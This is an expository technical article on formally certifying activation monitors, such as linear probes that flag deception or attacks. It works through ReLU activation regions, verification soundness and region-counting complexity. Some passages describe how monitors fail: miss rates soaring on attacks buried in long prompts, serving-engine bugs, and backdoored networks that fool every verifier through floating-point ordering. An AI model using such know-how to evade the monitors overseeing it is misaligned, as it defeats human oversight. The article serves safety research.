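# Using the piecewise-linear regions of neural networks to certify monitors of their internal activations

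## What it would mean to certify a monitor

In neural network verification, a branch of computer science, researchers prove mathematically that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. Activation monitoring is a newer practice in AI safety. Developers read the numbers a model computes internally while it runs, and raise an alarm when those numbers meet a condition they associate with deception, misuse or other problems.

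One proposal for certifying monitors relies on the fact that many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, which are easy to reason about exactly. If the alarm condition is also linear, a verifier might prove that no input in a given set produces activations that trigger the alarm. Testing cannot provide such a proof. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, that behavioural tests can confirm the presence of a capability but not its absence.

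### Layers, activations and transformers

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A basic layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, often the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The smallest example in Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has a single input x. The affine step gives 2x + 1, and the ReLU turns that into max(0, 2x + 1). The graph of this function has two straight pieces, one flat at zero to the left of x = −1/2 and one rising to the right of it. Stacking more such layers produces more pieces, but each piece is still straight, so the whole function is called piecewise linear.

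A network's activations are the numbers its intermediate layers compute. We write h(x) for the vector of activations at one chosen layer when the input is x. Later layers don't affect h(x), so a verifier can drop them and treat h as the output of a shorter network. Methods for proving properties of a network's outputs therefore apply to its activations without modification.

Large language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a long vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described these vectors as a residual stream: a running total to which every layer adds its result and from which every later layer reads. One transformer layer makes two additions. If h is the stream before the layer, then

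h′ = h + Attn(h), and after that h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block applies an affine map, a nonlinear function and another affine map to each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. The softmax function, which uses exponentials, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix and writes the result into the stream.

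Models also contain normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before it enters a block. Elhage and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both leave these steps out of their formulas, because for any one fixed input normalisation amounts to an affine map with a rescaling factor. That factor varies between inputs, so a proof about a set of inputs must account for it. Not all models use the ReLU, either. The original transformer used it in its MLP blocks, but Meta's Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, a smooth gated function.

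### What a monitor does, and how far a test result reaches

The usual monitor on activations is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b of an activation vector h is high for one group and low for the other. The monitor flags h whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The activation vectors a monitor flags make up its flagged region F, which for a linear probe is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Probes add little computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, and Google already runs some on its Gemini models.

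Developers judge a probe by its error rate on examples held out of training. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of the attacks in short test prompts. It missed 99.13% of the attacks that the researchers had buried in very long prompts, which developers could not have predicted from its error rate on the short ones.

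Statistics can stretch a test result some way beyond the examples tried. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out what it takes to set a threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of new harmless cases trigger the alarm. The answer is at least 59 independent harmless cases, 59 being the first power at which 0.95 drops below 0.05. But the resulting bound concerns the average over new cases from the same source. It gives no assurance about any particular input, and a user who is hunting for exceptions does not sample from that source. It also leaves open whether the monitor catches anything. One monitor in Gao's study scored 0.92 on the standard measure of how reliably unsafe runs rank above safe ones, yet at its preset threshold it caught none of 38 unsafe cases. (Gao had required 40 such cases and labels the result under-supported.)

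Trying everything is not an option. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different prompts of twenty tokens.

### The statement to prove

Let X be the input set, the collection of inputs that the guarantee is supposed to cover. The target is:

for every x in X, h(x) lies outside F.

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample to the property, here an x in X with h(x) in F. If they can show that none exists, they have proved the property (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). Albarghouthi calls properties of this type safety properties, meaning that the program must never reach a bad state. One much-studied example involves a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. X contains every situation in which the aircraft is fast and the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away. The property requires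 the network's score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 in all of these situations.

X can take many forms. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on guarantees about parts of networks, X consists of balls of a fixed radius around a list of known inputs, so it contains infinitely many points near those inputs. For a language model, X might be a set of texts, or a continuous set of token vectors that includes those texts and many points that correspond to no text. A proof for the continuous set also holds for the texts in it.

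The value of the proof depends on which inputs X contains. If F contains every activation vector that accompanies deceptive reasoning and X contains ordinary office requests, the proof rules out deceptive reasoning on those requests. If X contains attack prompts and F is the region that an attack detector flags, the same kind of proof would establish that the detector misses every attack in X. A developer who worries about missed attacks needs to prove instead that h(x) lies inside F for every x in X, which is the same mathematical problem with F replaced by its complement.

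Any such proof also applies only to one fixed set of weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies whether frozen probes stay reliable after routine changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). After any such change, the model computes a different h, so the certificate no longer holds and the proof must be run again.

### Three guarantees that sound alike

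People who speak of a "verified monitor" may have any of three things in mind:

- **Unreachability.** No input in X drives the activations into F.
- **Local robustness.** The monitor's verdict on one particular input stays the same under every small change to that input.
- **Correct reporting.** While the system runs, the monitor raises its flag exactly when the activations are in F.

An oven illustrates the difference between certifying a monitor and certifying robustness. X is the set of allowed dial settings, from 50 to 240, and F is the set of temperatures above 250 °C. The monitor is a warning lamp that should light when the temperature is in F. A robustness check would consider only small changes around one setting, for example up to two degrees either side of 200.

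| Oven | No setting passes 250 °C | Lamp steady around setting 200 | Lamp correct at every setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature matches the dial, but the lamp lights from 200 °C up | holds | fails | fails |
| Runs 20 °C too hot, lamp works | fails | holds | holds |
| Runs 50 °C too hot, lamp works | fails | fails | holds |
| Runs 20 °C too hot, bulb is dead | fails | holds | fails |

Robustness alone is not evidence of safety, since even a lamp with a dead bulb gives a verdict that never changes. A working lamp can also fail a robustness test. Its verdict has to change at some setting, and in the oven that runs 50 °C too hot, that is the setting under study. If the lamp works and the small changes stay within the allowed settings, unreachability implies robustness, because the lamp stays off at all of those settings. The converse fails because showing robustness around a thousand separate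 inputs leaves the inputs between them unchecked.

Albarghouthi describes robustness as the most-studied property of neural networks, and much of the published evidence on verification therefore concerns robustness rather than unreachability. Correct reporting depends largely on software, which a proof about h and F does not cover. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes the problems that arise when a probe is moved into vLLM, an engine for serving language models to many users. For Llama-family models, the obvious way to read a layer's output returns the MLP block's contribution instead of the residual stream. The engine also processes many requests in one batch and reshuffles them at every step, so the monitor has to track which row belongs to which request. If a probe runs out of time, the operator's settings determine whether the request goes through unchecked.

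Even a bug-free monitor receives slightly different numbers from one run to the next, because computers round differently depending on how the server groups requests. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Khatri trained 768 probes on three models and compared their verdicts across batch sizes and number formats. When both runs processed the same prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% when rounding had led the model to generate different text.

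### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can answer that a property is true, that it is false, or that it does not know. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if the property really is true whenever the answer is "true". A sound verifier may still answer "unknown" to every question. A complete one may not: given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. (Szász and colleagues define completeness more loosely, as answering "true" to every true property. A program that says "true" to everything would pass, so on that definition completeness is worth having only together with soundness.)

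Soundness matters most in a certificate, and the field's annual competition penalizes wrong answers heavily. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), describes a set of test problems in which every property is false, some with counterexamples that ordinary search methods struggle to find. A verifier that reports a proof of any of these properties probably has a bug.

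Soundness normally refers to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 equals 0 when evaluated from left to right but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Szász and colleagues prove that soundness for the exact network does not imply soundness for the deployed one. They also built networks with backdoors that activate only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

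### The argument in six premises

The case for certifying monitors through the linear pieces of a network rests on the following steps.

1. **Layers divide the input space into polyhedra**, sets that finitely many linear inequalities cut out, and on each polyhedron h is an affine function. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives the reason: once it is settled which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, every neuron's value is an affine function of the input.
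2. **Linear inequalities can describe the flagged region.** A linear probe needs only one. That remains so if the probe reports a probability: the usual formula gives a probability above 0.9 exactly when w·h + b exceeds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.
3. **Reachability is therefore decidable.** Provided that linear inequalities describe X as well, the question on each polyhedron is whether a list of linear inequalities has a common solution, which standard algorithms can settle. The polyhedra are finite in number, so a computer can in principle go through them all.
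4. **The computation is affordable at the sizes that matter.** *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that complete verification is NP-complete for the most popular architectures, meaning that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.
5. **Verifiers can handle the parts that are not piecewise linear.** In a transformer these include the softmax and the products inside attention, normalisation, and smooth functions such as SwiGLU.
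6. **X and F capture what people care about.** X has to include the inputs that matter, and F has to match the behaviour that its label names. Albarghouthi counts himself among the verification researchers who think that specifying the right property is harder than proving it.

If premise 4 or 5 fails, the user finds out because the verifier times out or returns "unknown", but if premise 6 fails, the verifier still returns "true" with a valid proof.

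## How ReLU layers divide input space into regions

For a network made only of affine maps and ReLUs, we can prove premise 1 in a few lines of algebra. We fix which neurons are on and which are off, then work out which inputs are consistent with that choice.

### From a pattern to an affine map

A neuron's pre-activation, z, is the input to its ReLU. The neuron is on if z is positive and off otherwise. An **activation pattern** lists whether each neuron is on or off for a given input, and an **activation region** is the set of inputs that share a pattern. Every input has exactly one pattern, so the regions cover the input space without overlapping.

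An on neuron multiplies z by 1 and an off neuron multiplies it by 0. Once the pattern is fixed, then, nothing nonlinear remains. Let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and constants of layer k, let aₖ be the vector that leaves the layer, and let a₀ be the input x. Write the layer's ones and zeros along the diagonal of a matrix Dₖ that is zero everywhere else. For every input in the region,

aₖ = Dₖ(Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

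The first layer gives a₁ = D₁W₁x + D₁b₁, which is affine in x. Substituting this into the second layer gives D₂W₂D₁W₁x plus a constant vector, which is affine again. At any depth, aₖ = Mₖx + cₖ, where

Mₖ = DₖWₖMₖ₋₁ and cₖ = Dₖ(Wₖcₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

starting from M₀ = I (the identity matrix) and c₀ = 0. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, derive an equivalent recursion. The collapsed matrix Mₖ does the work of k layers for as long as the pattern stays the same. It is also the matrix of the network's partial derivatives, which makes it easy to compute at any given input, as Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out.

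The same formulas describe the region itself. Neuron j of layer k is on exactly when its pre-activation is positive, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality in x:

(WₖMₖ₋₁x + Wₖcₖ₋₁ + bₖ)ⱼ > 0 if the neuron is on, and ≤ 0 if it is off.

The inequality for layer k uses a formula for layer k − 1 that holds only inside the region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid circularity by working layer by layer. The inequalities for the first layer involve only x and the weights. For inputs that satisfy them, the formula for a₁ is correct, so the inequalities for the second layer are also correct, and so on.

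These inequalities make every activation region a polyhedron, which may lack some faces where an inequality is strict. Each region is therefore convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs in it stays inside it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that activation regions are convex for every piecewise-linear activation function, including the leaky ReLU, which has a small nonzero slope below zero.

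Many patterns of ones (neuron on) and zeros (neuron off) do not occur for any input. For example, Sattelberg and colleagues give a network with the neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). No input turns the second on and the first off, because x₁ + x₂ would have to be both above 0 and at most −1. The number of patterns that occur affects how long a proof takes.

### Two neurons and a score

Take as input set the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The network has one layer with two neurons,

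h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and the monitor is a linear probe with the score s = h₁ + h₂. The neurons switch on and off along the two diagonals of the square, which cut it into four triangles that meet at the centre.

| Neurons on | Inequalities | Triangle | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0 | right | 2x₁ |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | top | x₁ + x₂ |
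| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0 | bottom | x₁ − x₂ |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | left | 0 |

In the top triangle, for instance, D₁ has the diagonal entries 1 and 0. The collapsed matrix D₁W₁ keeps the row (1, 1) of W₁ and replaces the row (1, −1) with zeros, so h = (x₁ + x₂, 0) and the score is x₁ + x₂. Formulas for neighbouring triangles agree along their common edge, so the score is continuous, although its gradient changes there. For example, x₁ equals x₂ on the diagonal between the right and top triangles, so their formulas, 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, are equal.

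A single region is enough to prove local robustness. Singla and Feizi measure the distance from an input to the nearest face of its polyhedron, and to the nearest point where the region's affine formula would change the verdict. The verdict can't change within the smaller of these distances. Suppose the monitor flags scores above 1. The input (0.8, 0) scores 1.6. It is about 0.57 from the diagonals that bound its region and 0.3 from the line 2x₁ = 1, where the formula reaches the threshold, so the monitor also flags every input within 0.3 of it. The input (0.8, 0.79) also scores 1.6, but it is only 0.007 from a diagonal, so the method guarantees the verdict only within that distance, although the nearest unflagged input is about 0.42 away. A useful proof for a whole input set has to account for every region the set touches.

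### Why boundaries bend in later layers

A neuron's boundary is the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. In the first layer this is a line, or in higher dimensions a hyperplane, the flat surface that a single linear equation defines. If we add a second-layer neuron to the example, g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), its boundary is where s = h₁ + h₂ = 1, which we can find from the table of regions. In the right triangle, the boundary is the vertical segment x₁ = 1/2 from (1/2, −1/2) to (1/2, 1/2). At (1/2, 1/2) it crosses the diagonal into the top triangle, where its equation becomes x₁ + x₂ = 1, and bends towards (0, 1). At its other end it bends into the bottom triangle and ends at (0, −1). In the left triangle s is 0 everywhere, so the boundary doesn't pass through it. The new neuron therefore cuts three of the four triangles in two, which makes seven regions.

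Hanin and Rolnick prove in general that, for almost all weights, a later neuron's boundary inside each region of the earlier layers is a piece of a single hyperplane, and that it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. The regions of a deep network therefore form a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) treats each region of the first few layers as a parent and the pieces the next layer cuts it into as its children. If a bound shows that a parent contains no counterexample, the verifier discards all its descendants without examining them. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street gives a few lines of code for the basic construction, which tries each on/off combination of the next layer's neurons in every parent region and keeps the combinations whose inequalities have a common solution.

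"Almost all weights" leaves out some simple cases. If the constant in g is 0 instead of −1, the boundary is the set where s = 0, which contains the entire left triangle. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU*, describe a similar network whose boundary fills a quadrant of the plane. They prove that randomly chosen weights have probability zero of producing such a case, but a designer can easily produce one by leaving out the constants. These cases don't invalidate a proof, because a pre-activation of exactly zero counts as off, so every input still has one pattern.

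### The network's input space and a layer's own input space

In the (h₁, h₂) plane, the boundary of g is the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1. In the input square, the inputs that turn g on form a bent, non-convex shape. The points (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) both score 1.1 and turn g on, but their midpoint, (0.1, 0), scores only 0.2.

*Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) makes this distinction for networks in general. Each layer divides its own input space into convex pieces and applies one affine map on each. The set of network inputs that reach a given piece may be non-convex or disconnected, and the map from those inputs to the layer's output may need several affine formulas. Overlaying the partitions from all layers up to that one, each traced back to the network's input, gives pieces that need only one formula each. These pieces are the activation regions derived above.

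A monitor inside a transformer usually has to do with the layer-local partition. It reads the residual stream at a chosen layer, and the nearest piecewise-linear object is the MLP block there. If u is the vector entering a ReLU block, the block computes B·ReLU(Au + p) + q, with fixed matrices A and B and fixed vectors p and q. On each polyhedron of its input space, the stream after the block is

u + BD(Au + p) + q = (I + BDA)u + BDp + q,

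where D again holds the ones and zeros. (This leaves out the normalisation step before the block.) The space involved is large but has a fixed size, however long the prompt. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) describes blocks that take a 768-dimensional vector for each token and have 3,072 neurons. Those neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so for them the polyhedra are an approximation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer with ReLU blocks, 220,738 sampled inputs produced 67,313 different patterns in the first block and 145,834 in the second.

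The number of layers included can also fall between these two extremes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) labels each polyhedron with a string of ones and zeros for all neurons from layer L to layer L + K. These polyhedra partition the input space of layer L. The paper shows a slice of such a partition for a late layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, using every neuron from that layer to the output. The layer's input has 40,768 dimensions, and starting from an earlier layer would have added many more boundaries.

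The layer-local view makes it harder to prove that a flag is unreachable, because a layer's input space can contain vectors that no network input produces. For example, the point (−1, 3) in the plane of h₁ and h₂ lies on the flagged side of h₁ + h₂ = 1, but h₁ and h₂ are ReLU outputs and cannot be negative. A verifier that starts from a layer's own input space therefore needs a set of vectors that includes everything the real inputs produce there. The proof misses cases if the set omits any of these vectors, while extra vectors may lead the verifier to report counterexamples that no prompt can cause.

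For a transformer, the two partitions have a simple relationship only when the prompt is a single token. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) analyses this case. Softmax gives a lone token a weight of 1 whatever its score, so attention reduces to a fixed linear map. Piecewise-linear MLP blocks then partition both the space of token vectors and the space at every later layer. With two or more tokens, the attention weights vary with the input, so this argument fails.

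### Six meanings of "linear region"

Papers on this subject often speak of a network's linear regions, and they don't all mean activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, no two of them equivalent. They illustrate the differences with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons each. It computes

f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
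|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if it has full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | a convex polyhedron on which f is affine, using as few as possible | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest connected open set on which f is affine | 3 |
| Closed connected region | a largest connected closed set of full dimension on which f is affine | 3 |
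| Affine region | a largest set of full dimension on which f is affine, connected or not | 3 |

Two of the seven activation regions, the left and right halves of the horizontal axis (where y = 0), have no area. The function f equals −y on three of the other five, which are adjacent. Merging these three would leave one region for each of the formulas 0, −x and −y. However, the merged −y region is not convex, because it spans 225 degrees around the origin. If the regions must be convex, it has to be split in two, which gives four regions in total.

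The last three definitions agree on this network but not on every network. Stargalla and colleagues give another function with nine open connected regions, eight closed connected regions and seven affine regions. The count never increases as we move down the list of definitions. Mixing up the definitions has caused small errors in the literature, including an algorithm by Wang that does not produce the kind of region its paper describes.

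A certificate needs activation regions because their inequalities and affine maps come directly from the weights, in a form that a solver for linear inequalities can use. A merged region may have no such description, because it may not be convex and a list of linear inequalities can only define a convex set. The four merged definitions also depend only on the function at the network's output, so their regions change with the probe. In the two-neuron example, all six definitions give four regions for the score h₁ + h₂. For a probe whose score is h₁ alone, the merged definitions give two regions, while the network still has four activation regions.

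The verifier may skip the thin regions if it treats the others as closed, replacing each > with ≥. Every point of a thin region lies on the edge of some full-dimensional region, and that region's formula gives the right value there because the network is continuous. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that the closed polyhedra built this way, layer by layer, cover the whole input space and that the network is affine on each. A verifier that skipped the thin regions but kept the strict inequalities would never check the horizontal axis in the network of Stargalla and colleagues. If the input set were a segment of that axis, the verifier would report a proof without checking any inputs.

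## How many regions there are, and what the number tells a verifier

Premise 3 relies on checking a network's activation regions one at a time. Each check is quick, but the number of regions in a large network has thousands of digits, so checking them all is infeasible. This does not refute premise 4, the claim that the computation is feasible, because some questions about networks with enormous numbers of regions have short proofs.

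### One layer

A layer of n neurons cuts its d-dimensional input space with n hyperplanes, one for each neuron. The mathematician Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that they make at most

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j objects from n. The count equals R(n, d) when the hyperplanes are in general position, which basically means, as Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain, that a small shift of the hyperplanes would not change it. Randomly chosen weights almost always satisfy this condition.

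The formula follows from adding hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so the n existing ones cut it into at most R(n, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two, so R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1). For example, two crossing lines divide a plane into four regions. A third line meets them at two points, which divide it into three pieces, so it adds three regions and brings the total to seven. The formula also gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Three neurons have eight on/off combinations, so one of them never occurs.

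When the input has at least as many dimensions as there are neurons, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so every activation pattern occurs. When neurons greatly outnumber dimensions, the number of regions is close to nᵈ/d!.

An MLP layer in a language model might take a 4,096-dimensional vector and have 16,384 neurons. If they are ReLU neurons, the formula gives roughly 10^4,000 regions, out of about 10^4,932 conceivable patterns. Any layer of this size with its hyperplanes in general position has exactly the number of regions the formula gives, so this is not just a worst case. A computer that checked a billion regions a second would check about 3 × 10^16 in a year.

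For a verifier, however, the relevant d is the dimension of the input set X, which can be much smaller than that of the space around it. The same 16,384 hyperplanes cut a line segment into at most 16,385 pieces and a flat two-dimensional patch into at most about 134 million. A verifier could therefore quickly go through every region on the line segment between two known activation vectors.

### How depth multiplies regions

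A second layer can cut every region of the first again. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026), which extends region counting to an idealised form of attention, gives the example of a network with two inputs and two layers of three neurons each. The first layer makes seven regions and the second cuts each into at most seven, for a maximum of 49.

Serra and colleagues' method lowers this maximum to 40. Where at most one first-layer neuron is on, the layer's output varies in at most one direction, so three second-layer neurons can cut that region into at most four pieces. Four of the eight patterns have at most one neuron on, and only one pattern is missing, so at least three of the seven regions are of this kind. The total is therefore at most 4 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 40. In general, a narrow early layer limits how finely all later layers can divide the input.

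Depth can still make the count grow exponentially. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove this by building networks that fold their input space. With one input x and three neurons, the next layer can form the sum

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 2) + ReLU(2x − 4).

As x goes from 0 to 3, this sum rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again. Every value strictly between 0 and 1 comes from three values of x between 0 and 3, so any boundary that a later neuron places at such a value appears three times in the input space. If the next layer stretches the interval from 0 to 1 back to length 3 and folds it again, later boundaries appear nine times. In the same way, a single cut through a folded sheet of paper leaves several cuts when the sheet is opened. With d inputs, the neurons of each layer form d groups, and each group folds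 one coordinate.

Serra and colleagues found the exact maximum number of regions for a network with one input and at least three neurons in every layer. The maximum is the product of (width + 1) over the layers, so ten layers of three neurons can have 4^10 = 1,048,576 regions, while a single layer of 30 neurons can have at most 31.

With more inputs, only upper and lower bounds on the maximum number of regions are available. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio gave an early lower bound, which later work raised. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) restates the early bound. The table applies the formulas to a network with two inputs and three layers of eight neurons.

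| Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|
| All on/off patterns of 24 neurons | 16,777,216 |
| Upper bound on the maximum (Serra and colleagues) | 50,653 |
| Lower bound on the maximum (Serra and colleagues) | 23,125 |
| Lower bound on the maximum (Montúfar and colleagues) | 9,472 |
| Lower bound on the maximum (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio) | 592 |
| One layer of 24 neurons, exact maximum | 301 |

This network therefore has at least 23,125 regions for some choice of weights, and at most 50,653 for any choice. Depth loses its advantage when there are more inputs than neurons. A single layer can then realise every on/off pattern, which Serra and colleagues prove a deep network with the same number of neurons cannot do.

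### How many regions ordinary networks have

The folding construction needs carefully coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. For a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, they prove that the expected number of activation regions per unit volume, in any sufficiently large cube, is at most

(TN)ᵈ/d!.

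The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' pre-activations change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster. Depth matters only through its effect on T. The total over the whole input space is estimated to be at most about Nᵈ/d!, the same as for a single layer of N neurons. For the network in the table, this gives 24²/2 = 288.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. A neuron adds a new region boundary each time its pre-activation crosses zero. To cross many times, the pre-activation must swing back and forth around that level, which takes steep slopes or precise coordination between weights and biases. Random initialisation rarely produces either. (Small changes to a folding network's weights do not destroy its regions, so Montúfar and colleagues can say that random weights have a nonzero chance of matching its count, though perhaps a minute one.)

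Training could in principle find such weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that T stays moderate during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted the regions of a network with three layers of 32 neurons as it trained. The estimate for this network is 96 regions along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. Along lines through images of handwritten digits, the count stayed close to 96. They also trained the network to memorise random labels on random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. The count rose with the amount of memorisation, but only by a small constant factor.

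Later estimates are also far below the theoretical maximum. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates about 4,400 regions for networks with two layers of 128 neurons and 7,060 for networks with four. The theoretical maximum is on the order of 10^7 for two layers and 10^15 for four.

Training also changes how regions are distributed. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that late in training, regions migrate towards the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the network classifies differently, and become much denser there than elsewhere. Beshkov (2026), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, found that in small networks that learned to tell concentric spheres apart, the regions containing data points were smaller in volume after training than before. The two results may describe different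 stages of training, since the 2024 paper also finds that the number of regions around data points first rises and later falls. Either way, an average over the whole input space can be a poor guide to the number of regions in a particular X.

Even if a network the size of a language model has far fewer regions than the maximum, it still has too many for a program to visit one by one. For a plain ReLU network with 4,096 inputs and 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, the upper bound of Serra and colleagues is about 10^128,000 regions, and the estimate of Hanin and Rolnick is about 10^10,400.

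### Counting regions is itself hard

Zaslavsky's formula gives the exact count for a single layer only when its hyperplanes are in general position. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, without this assumption, counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. In some of the hard cases, all the hyperplanes pass through the origin and the weights encode a graph. The number of regions then equals the number of ways to direct the graph's edges without creating a cycle, which is known to be hard to compute.

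It can be hard even to tell whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region. The proof turns a logical formula with n true/false variables into a network with n inputs. Each corner of the unit cube stands for one assignment of truth values. The network's output is positive at and near the corners whose assignments satisfy the formula, and zero everywhere else. The network therefore has one region if no assignment satisfies the formula, and at least two otherwise. Telling these cases apart solves the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

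This second result applies to the four definitions that merge pieces with the same affine formula. For activation regions, deciding whether a network has more than one is trivial, because it does whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight.

Approximate counting is no easier under the merged definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate of the region count within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1. For 20 inputs, that factor is about a million.

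A program can count activation regions by going through all 2^N patterns, testing whether each pattern's inequalities have a solution, and storing only a running total. This takes exponential time, but its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the network. A more sophisticated search can also count affine regions, the most heavily merged kind, in polynomial memory.

### Many regions, easy proofs

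None of these results shows that a network with many regions is hard to verify. Adding neurons that don't affect the monitor gives a simple counterexample. The two-neuron network of the previous section has four activation regions, and its monitor uses the score s = h₁ + h₂. If we add 1,000 neurons to the layer, with boundaries in general position, and give each a weight of zero in the probe, the plane has 502,504 activation regions. The score is the same function as before, and a verifier can delete the extra neurons before it starts, so every statement about the score is as easy to prove as it was. With enough input dimensions, k such neurons can multiply the count by 2ᵏ.

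One might suspect that the trick works only because the extra neurons are useless. But the networks that Stargalla and colleagues use to prove that counting is hard have no useless neurons. They compute

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x).

Suppose f is a monitor's score, linear inequalities describe X, and the developer wants to prove that every input in X scores above a threshold. The verifier introduces a variable tᵢ for each neuron, requires tᵢ ≥ 0 and tᵢ ≥ wᵢ·x, and minimises t₁ + … + tₙ over X. At the minimum, each tᵢ equals its neuron's output, so the sum is the lowest score in X. This is a single linear program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time, even for networks whose regions are #P-hard to count. The method works only if every neuron has a nonnegative weight in the score. It finds only the minimum, so it can show that a detector fires on all of X but not that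 it never fires there.

The same paper also shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether two one-hidden-layer networks, with weights of any sign, compute the same function on every input. The algorithm subtracts one network from the other and groups the neurons that share a hyperplane. If the kinks cancel along every hyperplane, the difference is a single affine function, and evaluating it at d + 1 suitably chosen points, where d is the number of inputs, shows whether it is zero. For two networks with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons each, that means sorting 32,768 neurons and evaluating the difference at 4,097 points, although each network may have 10^4,000 regions. The same question is coNP-complete for networks with two hidden layers, so this algorithm does not extend to deep networks.

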